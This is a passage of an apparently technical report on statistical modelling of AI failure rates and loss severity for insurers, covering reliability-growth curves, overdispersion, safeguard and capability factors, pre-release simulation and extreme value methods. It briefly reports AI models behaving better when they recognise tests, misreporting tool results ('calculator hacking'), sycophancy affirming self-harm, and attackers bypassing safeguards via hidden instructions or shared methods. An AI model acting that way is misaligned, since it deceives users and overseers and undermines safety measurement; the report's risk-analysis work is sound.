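Bev Littlewood's models drop the assumption that all faults are equally likely to cause a failure. Suppose one fault causes a failure every month on average and 99 others each cause one every 100 months. The total rate is 1.99 failures a month. Removing the frequent fault roughly halves it, but removing any of the others afterwards lowers it by only about 1%. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so reliability improves quickly at first and then more slowly. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) says that software engineers' experience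 supports this pattern of many rare faults and a few frequent ones. A Goel–Okumoto curve fitted to the early improvement would then predict too few later failures.

### When an update adds new faults

All these software models assume that repairs remove faults, but updates to AI systems can also add them. Retraining a system to correct one kind of failure may change its behaviour on unrelated tasks.

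Suppose that after two years an update adds 20 faults to the invented program. The number of remaining faults rises from 5.4 to 25.4, and the failure rate rises almost fivefold. An analyst who kept using the old curve would expect 1.2 failures in the next quarter instead of the correct 5.6.

Some models allow for imperfect repair. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) describes one by Mahapatra and Roy, with separate probabilities that a repair removes a fault, fails to remove it or introduces another. In a simplified version of the Goel–Okumoto model where each repair adds r new faults on average, the failure rate changes in proportion to e^(−φ(1−r)t). With r = 0.5, the rate falls half as fast as it does when repairs add no faults, and the expected number of failures over the program's lifetime doubles from 40 to 80. The rate stays constant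 if r = 1 and grows if r is above 1.

This covers new faults that come from repairs. An AI developer may also replace a model to make it more capable, whether or not the old one has failed, and the new faults then arrive all at once. This breaks a different assumption in each model:

| Model | Assumption that fails | Likely error after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | Every period has the same probabilities | Quarters before the update hold the estimate down |
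| Log-linear | The rate changes by a steady percentage | The regression treats a single jump as continuing growth |
| Power law | Failures follow one smooth curve from a single starting date | The curve averages over the old and new versions |
| Goel–Okumoto | The supply of faults is finite and repairs add none | The forecast continues to fall towards zero |
| Littlewood | The most frequent faults have mostly gone | The forecast omits new faults that cause frequent failures |

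One remedy is to start a new curve with each major release. ReliaSoft recommends the Crow model for tracking reliability within a test phase but not across phases, and a release can mark the start of a new phase. However, starting a new curve leaves less data to fit. If the invented insurer's companies had all changed models after the fourth quarter, only the counts 3, 4, 5 and 6 would describe the current version. They give a slope of 0.23 with a standard error of 0.22, which is consistent with both a falling rate and one that doubles in just over three months. Restarting the curve at every release would soon leave almost no data for each one. The alternative is to keep the whole record and add variables for model versions and safeguards to the regression.

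### When counts vary more than a Poisson model allows

Even with the right trend, real counts often vary more than a Poisson model predicts. Statisticians call this overdispersion. Its usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution, which has the same mean, μ, but a larger variance:

variance = μ + μ²/k

A smaller k means more variation, and the distribution approaches the Poisson as k becomes very large. The invented company expects four failures a year. With k = 4, the variance is twice the Poisson variance, the chance of eight or more failures rises to 11%, and the chance of none rises to 6%.

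Parodi and colleagues show that the negative binomial results if the uncertain rate follows a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities. It also results if failures arrive in clusters whose sizes follow a particular pattern. The annual counts have the same distribution in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which explanation is right. Parodi and colleagues add that a gamma-distributed rate is a very special case, which actuaries use mainly for convenience.

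Differences between operators can also be mistaken for a change over time. Lindqvist recounts a 1963 study by Frank Proschan of air-conditioning failures on Boeing 720 aircraft. When Proschan pooled the intervals between failures, the failure rate seemed to fall as time passed since the last failure. But he found no significant trend on the individual planes, which had different failure rates. A plane that had gone a long time without a failure was more likely to be a reliable one. When Lindqvist and colleagues later fitted a model that allowed for differences between planes, they found a slight rise in the rate over time. An insurer that pools careful and careless users of AI agents could make the same mistake.

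Overdispersion also weakens the evidence for a trend. If the variance of each count in the invented record were twice its mean, the standard error of the slope would rise from 0.10 to 0.14. The 95% range would then run from −0.01 to 0.54, which just includes zero growth. The record shows no sign of overdispersion, because its counts lie closer to the fitted curve than those of a real Poisson process usually would. With so few quarters, an analyst may have to estimate the extra variation from a larger set of similar losses.

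### Giving less weight to old data

An analyst can let the rate drift instead of choosing a curve, and rely mainly on recent quarters. Harvey and Fernandes (1989) introduced a widely used model of this kind in *Time series models for count or qualitative observations*. It describes uncertainty about the current rate with a gamma distribution whose parameters are A, a discounted count of past failures, and B, a discounted total of past exposure. The estimated rate is A/B.

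Each quarter, the analyst multiplies A and B by a discount factor, ω, between 0 and 1. This leaves the estimate unchanged but increases its uncertainty, because the rate may have changed since the last count. The analyst then adds the new quarter's failures to A and its exposure to B. Ahn, Jeong and Lu (2021), in *A simple Bayesian state-space model for the collective risk model*, set out these steps for insurance claims. They show that the forecast is a weighted average in which older quarters get progressively less weight. They also show that the next count follows a negative binomial distribution, so the model automatically allows for some overdispersion.

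With ω = 0.7 and equal exposure in every quarter, the latest count in the invented record has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.7, the one before that 0.49, and so on. The weighted sum of losses is 13.5 and the weights add up to 3.14, so the estimate is about 4.3 losses a quarter. Other discount factors give different answers:

| Discount factor ω | Sum of the weights, in quarters | Estimated losses per quarter | Standard deviation of the next count |
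|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 8.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 3.1 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 |

All these estimates are below the latest count of 6. A weighted average cannot exceed the largest value it averages, so no discount factor would give a forecast above 6 for this record, however steadily losses had been growing. Discounted estimates lag behind growth. With ω = 0.7, the estimate is 4.3, a level the log-linear curve reached midway between the sixth and seventh quarters. *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016) explains that a closely related model lags because it allows the rate to change but does not predict the direction of the change.

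The same lag follows an update that adds faults. If the failure rate jumps to a new level and stays there, an established estimate with ω = 0.7 closes 30% of the gap after one quarter, 51% after two and 76% after four. A lower discount factor closes the gap faster but makes the estimate more sensitive to chance variation. Fernandes (1990), in *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models*, says useful values are usually above 0.8, so 0.7 is heavy discounting. ω is difficult to estimate from a short record. In his simulations with small and moderate samples, a significant share of the estimates were exactly 1, which means no discounting, even when the true value was lower.

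Fernandes also shows how to remove the lag by combining discounting with a trend. The analyst multiplies the drifting level by exp(bt) and discounts only the variation that the trend doesn't explain. With b fixed at 0.264 and ω at 0.7, the estimated rate for the latest quarter of the invented record rises from 4.3 to 6.3. However, this method again assumes steady growth, and 24 losses are only enough to place the slope b between 0.07 and 0.46.

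## Linking the rate to capabilities, safeguards and model versions

The curves in the previous section make the failure rate depend on calendar time. Time is a proxy for the causes of change in the rate, namely more capable models, changed safeguards and riskier tasks. It is a good proxy only while these keep changing at the same pace. An insurer may know that a more capable model with stricter safeguards will arrive in May, but can't include that information in a curve that depends only on time.

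### Three factors behind the rate per use

One way to bring in causes is to write the rate per use as a product:

rate per use = P(dangerous occasion) × P(system can do the harm) × P(safeguards fail)

A dangerous occasion is a task in which a harmful failure could happen, for example because a web page contains hidden instructions to steal data. The later probabilities are the chance that the system can do the harm on such an occasion and, if it can, the chance that the safeguards don't stop it.

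Suppose that one in 5,000 of the invented company's tasks is a dangerous occasion, or 400 a year. Its old model can do the harm in 20% of them, and the safeguards fail 5% of the time. Multiplying these two percentages gives 0.01, so the expected number of failures is two per million tasks, or four a year, as before. A new model can do the harm in 80% of dangerous occasions, but stricter safeguards fail only 1% of the time. The product falls to 0.008, and the expected number of failures to 3.2 a year.

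The new version looks 20% safer than the old one, but it is four times as dangerous if the safeguards fail completely. The table shows how many failures to expect in a year if someone removes or bypasses the safeguards for part of that year.

| Days without working safeguards | Old version, failures a year | New version, failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
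| 30 | 10.2 | 29.2 |

Running without safeguards for a little more than one day a year cancels the improvement. A curve fitted to the failure counts before such a day would show only a slight decline.

Each factor needs its own evidence. Safety benchmarks are poor evidence of how often dangerous occasions arise, because their designers fill them with dangerous requests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying benchmark results by estimates of how common each kind of request is. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm. If such requests make up about 5 in 10,000 of all requests, roughly one request in 100,000 is a self-harm request that the model doesn't refuse. At the same refusal rate, a type of request 100 times as common would produce 100 times as many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated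 Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead multiplies the failure probability found in tests directly by the number of queries. This gives the right number of failures only if dangerous occasions are as common in the tests as in real use.

For misuse, the second factor depends on whether a model can do what an attacker asks. For accidents, it also depends on how often the model does the harmful thing unprompted, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends assessing a system's propensities as well as its capabilities.

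Multiplying averages is correct only if the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose there are two equally common types of dangerous occasion. The new model can do the harm in every occasion of the first type, where the safeguards fail 2% of the time, and in 60% of occasions of the second type, where the safeguards never fail. The averages are still 80% and 1%, but the average of the product is 0.010, not the 0.008 obtained by multiplying the averages. A more capable model may also attract more attackers and riskier tasks, which increases the number of dangerous occasions.

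### Separating effects that arrive together

With enough data, an analyst could estimate the effects of capability and safeguards by adding them to the Poisson regression from the previous section:

log(expected count) = log E(t) + a + bt + c × capability + s × safeguard strength

Developers often deliberately change capabilities and safeguards in the same release, because their safety frameworks require stronger safeguards before they release a model that reaches a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples from three companies. OpenAI first activated its safeguards for "High capability" models with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking, Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 to Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind added mitigations when Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

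Statisticians call this confounding. If the invented company's failure rate falls by 20% after a release, the greater capability may have multiplied the rate by 4 and the new safeguards by 0.2. But multipliers of 1 and 0.8, or 10 and 0.08, would fit the record equally well. These explanations lead to the same forecast as long as capability and safeguards keep changing together in the same way, but to very different forecasts for a month in which the safeguards fail. The trend term bt makes the effects even harder to separate, because it can absorb part of either one.

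Release dates don't mark every change either. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations with successive GPT-5 models. For the typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI updated system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives) and made other adjustments during those weeks. An insurer that records only the model's name would miss such changes.

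**Staggered releases** help separate a new version's effect from other changes because some customers keep the old version while others switch. Suppose half of the companies in the invented register move to a new version in July, and a new kind of attack appears in the same quarter. Failures per million tasks rise from 2.0 to 2.4 among the companies that switched and from 2.0 to 3.0 among the others. The new version would look 20% worse if compared only with the previous quarter, but its failure rate is 20% lower than the rate among the companies that waited.

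Companies that switch early may differ from those that wait, so the developer should ideally choose at random which companies switch first. For a 20% difference between the two groups to exceed two standard errors, each group needs roughly 160 failures, or about 80 million tasks at two failures per million. The comparison measures only the combined effect of the release, unless the developer introduces the new model and the new safeguards on different dates.

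**Tests with safeguards on and off** can separate the two effects before release. Suppose that testers stage 1,000 dangerous occasions for every combination of the invented company's models and safeguards. If the factors are independent, they should expect these numbers of harmful failures:

| | Safeguards off | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 200 | 10 | 2 |
| New model | 800 | 40 | 8 |

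Customers would see only the change from 10 failures to 8. The other cells show how much each change contributed. They can also show whether the factors are independent. If the new model had 80 failures with the old safeguards instead of 40, that would mean the more capable model gets past those safeguards more often. Where the safeguards work well, there are still few failures, so the estimated rate is uncertain. Eight failures in 800 attempts are consistent with a safeguard failure rate from about 0.4% to 2%.

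Staged tests also have to look real, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will make the measured failure rate too low. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Rollbacks, in which a developer withdraws a version and restores the previous one, provide a second comparison. If failures rise after a release and fall after the rollback, the release is more likely to have caused the rise. However, developers tend to roll back when failures have been unusually frequent, and failures often become less frequent afterward by chance. At a constant average rate of two failures a month, about one month in seven has four or more. A developer that rolled back after each of these months would see failures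 at least halve on average in the following month, even if both versions were equally safe.

### Learning from earlier versions

After a release, the insurer has a long record for a system that is no longer running and a short one for its replacement. The two versions are usually related but not identical, so it makes sense to keep the old data at a reduced weight rather than discard it or merge it with the new data at full weight.

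Suppose that the old version had 2 failures in 1,000,000 tasks and the new one has had none in 100,000. The calculation starts from a gamma prior with a shape of 0.5 and a rate of zero, which in effect adds half a failure and no tasks to the record. Williams and colleagues use nearly the same correction to avoid estimates of exactly zero. If each old task and failure counts with weight w, the estimated rate for the new version is

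(0.5 + 2w + 0) / (1,000,000w + 100,000)

The first column of results below applies this formula. The other two show how the estimates would change if the new version had different records.

| Weight on old data | No failures in 100,000 tasks | One failure in 100,000 tasks | No failures in 1,000,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 per million | 15.0 per million | 0.5 per million |
| 0.2 | 3.0 per million | 6.3 per million | 0.8 per million |
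| 1 | 2.3 per million | 3.2 per million | 1.3 per million |

Ignoring the old version gives the highest estimate in the first column, even though the new version has not failed. With so few tasks, the half failure from the prior determines the whole result. A single failure triples the estimate if the old data are ignored, but raises it by only 40% if they get full weight. Choosing the weight involves the same trade-off as discounting in the previous section, between a steady estimate and one that responds quickly to change, but here old data lose weight only when the version changes. What a record without failures can establish is covered in the section on catastrophic losses.

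The right weight depends on how much versions usually differ. Williams and colleagues give some idea of this by reporting rates for nine kinds of disallowed content across GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The rate for self-harm content changed little, from 5.6 per 100,000 responses to 5.5, 5.0 and 3.7. The rate for hateful content went from 11.4 to 38.0, then to 17.8 and 39.0. The median of the 27 changes between successive versions was about 1.5-fold, whether up or down, and eight were more than twofold.

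A rough calculation turns this into a weight. The logarithm of a rate estimated from K failures has a variance of about 1/K. A median change of 1.5-fold corresponds to a variance between versions of about 0.36, and allowing for both gives

w ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.36K)

With the two failures in the example, the weight is about 0.6. With 200 failures it falls to about 0.014, because the old record then measures the old version precisely but still can't show how the new version differs. However long the old record is, it provides no more evidence about the new version than about three failures would. These figures are rough, since some of the changes between GPT-5 versions are due to chance and disallowed chat content may not behave like financial losses.

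Partial pooling estimates each model version's failure rate using data from the other versions as well as its own. The analyst assumes that each version has its own rate, drawn from a common distribution, and estimates the centre and spread of that distribution from all the versions together. A version with little data gets an estimate close to the family average, and one with a long record gets an estimate close to its own observed rate. The spread determines how strongly the versions influence each other, so the analyst doesn't have to choose how much weight to give the other versions. But three or four versions are too few to estimate the spread well, and a new model can differ from its predecessors by more than they differed from each other.

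Pooling also works better on the separate factors than on the overall rate. How often dangerous occasions arise depends largely on the customers, so old data on their frequency may remain useful after an update. A release can suddenly change the model's capabilities, but developers can measure those again with tests.

A company's first AI system has no earlier version to draw on. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests starting from the distribution for a comparable process. For an AI-run warehouse picking robot, this could be the distribution of picking times before the company introduced AI. The analyst updates the distribution as data from the new system arrive, and tests whether its shape still fits.

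### Does a more capable system fail less often?

Trout and colleagues argue that the reliability of AI agents is improving more slowly than their capability, so a forecaster who simply assumes that failures fall as models improve may be too optimistic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for general assistants, such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used only the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors.

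Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail, then asked the models how confident they were in their results. They designed their reliability measures to be separate from accuracy. For example, their score for consistent outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an equally accurate agent with an 80% chance of success on every task scores 0.36.

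Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A rising accuracy score is therefore not enough reason to lower the failure rate per use in a loss model by the same proportion.

But the overall score leaves out safety, the measure closest to a harmful failure, which the researchers report separately because an average could hide rare, severe failures. On τ-bench, they counted violations such as charging the wrong amount or changing a booking without authorisation, and the latest models committed markedly fewer. So the study is evidence that consistency has improved slowly, but not that harmful failures have stayed level. Its safety results are also limited, because another AI model judged the violations, and 26 tasks with five attempts each give only 130 runs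 per model, too few to measure rates of a few per million.

Inconsistency also affects accidents and misuse differently. A company suffers each time its agent fails, while an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt has a 20% chance of working and attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. An analyst who set the capability factor to 0.2 for such an attacker would greatly underestimate it.

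The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported that safeguards on newer models generally take more effort to break, though progress varies between developers and types of misuse. Its testers have still found ways around safeguards. Effort is hard to convert into a failure probability because once someone shares a working method, other attackers can use it without having to find it themselves. The probability of safeguard failure could then jump from 1% to nearly 100% for everyone who has the method.

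### Comparing predictions with what happened after release

Williams and colleagues made the most detailed published comparison of failure rates predicted before release with those seen afterwards. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader checked these responses for misbehaviour. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model, so the two rates were comparable. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

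Because the conversations come from ordinary use, they contain dangerous occasions about as often as real traffic does. The method therefore estimates the product of all three factors directly, as long as users don't change their behaviour. It can't show what would happen if one factor changed alone.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final predictions after the release but before looking at the results. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

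| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rise in misstated tool results almost exactly. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted.

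Across three releases, when a category's rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the subset of these categories covered by OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts, the tests predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time and the simulation 92%. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2 did about as well overall. The simulation was more accurate than this assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, it was more accurate in 8. This is a good argument for pooling, because the previous version's rate is a strong starting point and simulation adds most when a release changes behaviour.

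Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live product, such as how tools worked. When the researchers ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on its own conversations, the rates still differed from those in real use. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live environment would have reduced the largest error from 21-fold to about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for chat, but agents that change files and accounts are harder to simulate. The study comes from the developer and uses data that outsiders can't check. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold when the researchers used public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones.

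Someone also has to think of a failure in advance to predict it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy in April 2025, which led the model to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Williams and colleagues try to reduce this problem by searching the simulated responses for new kinds of misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, their search found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind they knew of from that period.

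### Turning benchmark scores into risk estimates

Simulation needs a record of similar use, which doesn't exist for many kinds of misuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation, has instead asked experts to connect benchmark scores to harm. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, used a hacking benchmark called Cybench. For example, an expert who learns that a model can solve a particular Cybench task might raise their estimate of the chance that an attacker creates working malware.

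Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, expanded this into models of nine types of cyberattack. Like Anterola and colleagues, they multiply attempts, probability of success and damage, but estimate the number of attackers separately from the attempts each makes per year. The attackers and their attempts correspond to dangerous occasions in the three-factor formula, and the probability of success combines the attacker's ability with the victim's defences. The estimates assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, so an analyst would need to add the effect of its safeguards.

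The researchers order the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and choose about five. For each task, they ask what value a factor would take if this were the hardest task the AI could solve. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, then discussed and revised their estimates. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, so the researchers used an AI model to play five different experts for all nine scenarios. A simulation then combined the answers into a distribution of expected annual losses.

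In seven of nine scenarios, the models showed higher risk with AI at its October 2025 capability level than without AI. In the other two, the risk was lower. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to a flaw in the method. The simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average even when their best guess barely changed.

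Human and simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average, but for quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the model multiplies its factors, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

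Their approach is more useful for showing which assumptions matter. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine scenarios, so a model that included only the probability of success would have missed much of it. But *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the method treats the number of attackers as independent of their probability of success, even though easier attacks should attract more people. If the probability of success doubles and twice as many attackers try, successful attacks quadruple.

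The estimates can also go out of date quickly. The October 2025 level corresponds to a model that solved 55% of Cybench's tasks. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Trout and colleagues describe as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Once models can solve every task in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which is more dangerous, and experts have to start again with a harder benchmark. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) suggests reducing this work by training a statistical model on past studies of how much AI helped people do harmful tasks, then using it to predict a new version's effect from its benchmark scores. Researchers would repeat the human studies only as spot checks or when the predicted effect passed a set threshold.

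Such predictions need some real data for calibration. Anterola and colleagues could calibrate their own model for cyberattacks with public incident data and tests in simulated networks, but they found the evidence for biological weapons too thin to set even a minimum threshold. Where losses do occur, the SaferAI methodology proposes that analysts review a model's assumptions if it predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold but consistently measured annual losses barely change.

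## Modelling the size of losses when the worst cases grow

A falling failure rate doesn't guarantee lower risk. Suppose the invented company from the first section halves its failure rate from 4 to 2 a year while its tail index falls from 2 to 1.5. Its expected annual loss drops from $400,000 to $300,000, but its largest failure in a 1-in-200 year nearly doubles, from $1.41 million to $2.71 million.

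Estimating severity also requires different data. Every recorded failure helps to estimate the rate, but only the large ones help much with the tail. An analyst can usually fit the two models separately. Hofert and colleagues show that if large losses arrive as a Poisson process and their sizes don't depend on how many there are, the likelihood (the probability of the recorded losses under given parameters) splits into one factor for the rate and another for severity.

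### The generalized Pareto distribution

The standard model applied one power law to every loss above $50,000. Real losses rarely follow a single formula over their whole range, because a mistaken refund and a fatal accident have little in common. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, avoids this problem by modelling only the losses above a high threshold, u. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, whatever the smaller losses look like. For heavy tails, its formula is

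P(Z − u > y, given Z > u) = (1 + y / (ασ))^(−α)

Here σ is the scale, which stretches or shrinks all the excesses by the same factor, and α is the tail index. Most papers use the shape parameter ξ = 1/α instead of α. If σ equals u/α, the formula reduces to the power law of the standard model.

When α is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, and when α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite too. If the mean is infinite, the average of the recorded losses never settles, because every so often a new loss is large enough to pull it up again.

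Unlike a change in scale, a change in the tail index matters most for the very largest losses, where there are the fewest data to detect it with. Suppose that losses above $1 million have a tail index of α = 1 and a scale of σ = $1 million, so that 1% of them exceed $100 million and 0.01% exceed $10 billion. Doubling the scale roughly doubles both percentages. If instead the losses follow a power law with α = 0.8, the percentage above $100 million rises 2.5-fold and the percentage above $10 billion rises 6.3-fold.

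### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low includes ordinary losses that don't follow the generalized Pareto distribution, which biases the estimate, while one that is too high leaves too few losses for a precise estimate. Fitting the model at several thresholds helps check the choice. If the distribution is correct above u, it is also correct above any higher threshold, with the same α, so the estimates of α should stay roughly constant as the threshold rises.

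In *Understanding the Economic Determinants of the Severity of Operational Losses*, Hambuckers, Groll and Kneib studied 41,871 losses at the Italian bank UniCredit between 2005 and 2014, far more data than an AI insurer is likely to have. They kept only the largest quarter of losses of each type, 10,217 in total. When they lowered the threshold to the smallest recorded loss, the model appeared to fit poorly in diagnostic plots. Raising it to the 90th percentile gave similar main results.

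Hofert and colleagues had 950 losses and set their threshold at the median, £11.02 million. This is low for a method that relies on a high threshold, but they judged the 90th percentile, which would have left about 95 losses, to be impossible with their sample. The insurer with 24 losses above $1 million has even less room to raise its threshold. With α = 1, a threshold of $5 million would leave it about five losses.

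### A method for changing frequency and severity

The method for operational losses that Hofert and colleagues published in 2016 combines the Poisson regression described in an earlier section with a generalized Pareto distribution. The parameters of this distribution can also change over time and differ between business lines.

About 70% of the researchers' 1,387 events happened in the United States or Britain. Nearly a third of the events had no reported loss, which left 950 losses across ten business lines, with between 12 and 226 in each. The smallest lines had too few losses for separate models to be useful, so the researchers fitted one model to all the data and let its parameters vary by line.

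For the rate, they used

log λ = f(business line) + h(t)

where h is a natural cubic spline, a smooth curve made by joining cubic pieces. They compared curves of increasing flexibility, from one to eight degrees of freedom, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and chose three.

Severity is harder because the estimates of ξ and σ are linked: a heavier tail with a smaller scale can fit the data almost as well. An algorithm that adjusts them in turn may then fail to converge. Hofert and colleagues therefore replaced the scale with ν = log((1 + ξ)σ), which makes the two estimates roughly independent. Both ξ and ν can follow their own curves over time. The method looks for the curves that maximise

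log-likelihood − γ₁ ∫ h_ξ″(t)² dt − γ₂ ∫ h_ν″(t)² dt

The integrals measure how sharply the curves bend, and larger values of γ make the curves smoother. The algorithm updates ξ while holding ν fixed and smooths the result, then does the same for ν while holding ξ fixed. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in the fitted model. It converts each loss into a residual that measures how extreme the loss was for its business line and year. It then draws residuals at random, converts them back into artificial losses and refits the model. After many repetitions, the spread of the refitted estimates gives a 95% interval.

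In the model they selected, the tail index, which measures how heavy the tail is, differs between business lines but stays constant over time. The scale of large losses also differs between lines, and it changes by a steady percentage each year. In 80% of cases, the estimates suggested an infinite mean. The axis on their chart of the loss with a 0.1% chance of being exceeded, which includes 95% intervals, runs from £100 million to £100 trillion.

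The evidence for a constant tail index ξ is weaker than it looks. The only listed model with a time trend in ξ held ν constant, so the analysis didn't test whether both changed together. The data also lacked company size, so a trend in losses could partly reflect company growth.

Other researchers modelled loss size using possible causes instead of time. *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates* applied a similar method to several industries and found that firms with more of certain internal control weaknesses had larger losses. An AI insurer could use the same approach to test whether companies with weaker safeguards have larger losses. Hambuckers and colleagues let both scale and shape depend on 20 economic indicators, and found that extreme losses at UniCredit were more likely when European growth was high and Italian unemployment was low.

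They also showed that two series that both drift over time can appear related even when neither affects the other. In their simulations with drifting variables, penalising each added variable reduced this problem, but with 4,000 losses the method still tended to miss variables that mattered. The same problem applies to AI because AI use, model capability and spending on safeguards have all been rising, so any of them could appear to explain a rise in severity.

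### What a small sample can show

For losses that follow a power law above the threshold, the standard estimate of the tail index is

α̂ = n / Σ log(Zᵢ / u)

with a standard error of about α̂/√n. Suppose the insurer's 24 losses give an estimate of 1. The standard error is 0.20, so the 95% range is about 0.6 to 1.4. At the lower end, one large loss in 16 exceeds $100 million, and at the upper end, one in 630. The range includes both finite and infinite means, so the insurer can't tell from its record whether an uncapped expected loss even exists.

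Detecting a change is even harder. An analyst needs about 190 large losses in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in α from 1.2 to 0.9 at the usual 5% significance level. The insurer would need almost eight years of data both before and after the change to collect that many at its latest rate of six a quarter. With 24 losses in each period, it could reliably detect only a fall of more than half, such as from 1.2 to 0.5.

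Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume an exact power law above the threshold. If the analyst also has to estimate the scale, the standard error at α = 1 doubles to 0.41, and the number of losses needed in each period rises from 190 to about 800. Few AI insurers will have that many large losses before the technology changes again. Most will have to use a tail index estimated from similar risks and test how much the result depends on it.

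### Caps on the largest loss

An insurer can avoid an infinite mean by capping what it pays. With a power law above the threshold u and a cap c, the average payment for a loss above u is

u × [1 + ((c/u)^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

or u × [1 + log(c/u)] when α = 1. The table applies this to losses above $1 million, using the insurer's range for α.

| Tail index | Average, capped at $1 billion | Average, capped at $100 billion | Average, no cap |
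|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $38.1 million | $248.5 million | infinite |
| 1.0 | $7.9 million | $12.5 million | infinite |
| 1.4 | $3.3 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

Raising the cap a hundredfold hardly changes the average when α = 1.4, but raises it more than sixfold when α = 0.6. In the second case, the choice of cap largely determines the estimate, even if every loss in the insurer's record is far below both caps.

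An insurance contract caps the insurer's loss, but someone else bears any loss above the cap. Trout and colleagues expect private markets to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below $50 billion and almost none above that. A government planning for such a catastrophe can't use the insurers' cap, because it may have to bear the rest of the loss. It would need to estimate the largest loss that is physically possible, and records of past losses are of little help with that.

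### Are AI losses developing a heavier tail?

In a section called "Signs of Thickening Tails", Trout and colleagues argue that the largest losses from AI incidents are growing. They begin with Air Canada, whose chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022. The airline later had to honour the discount. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google, claiming that false statements in Google's AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues also cite a growing number of wrongful death lawsuits, which they think could each settle for millions or tens of millions. Their last example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview and related models.

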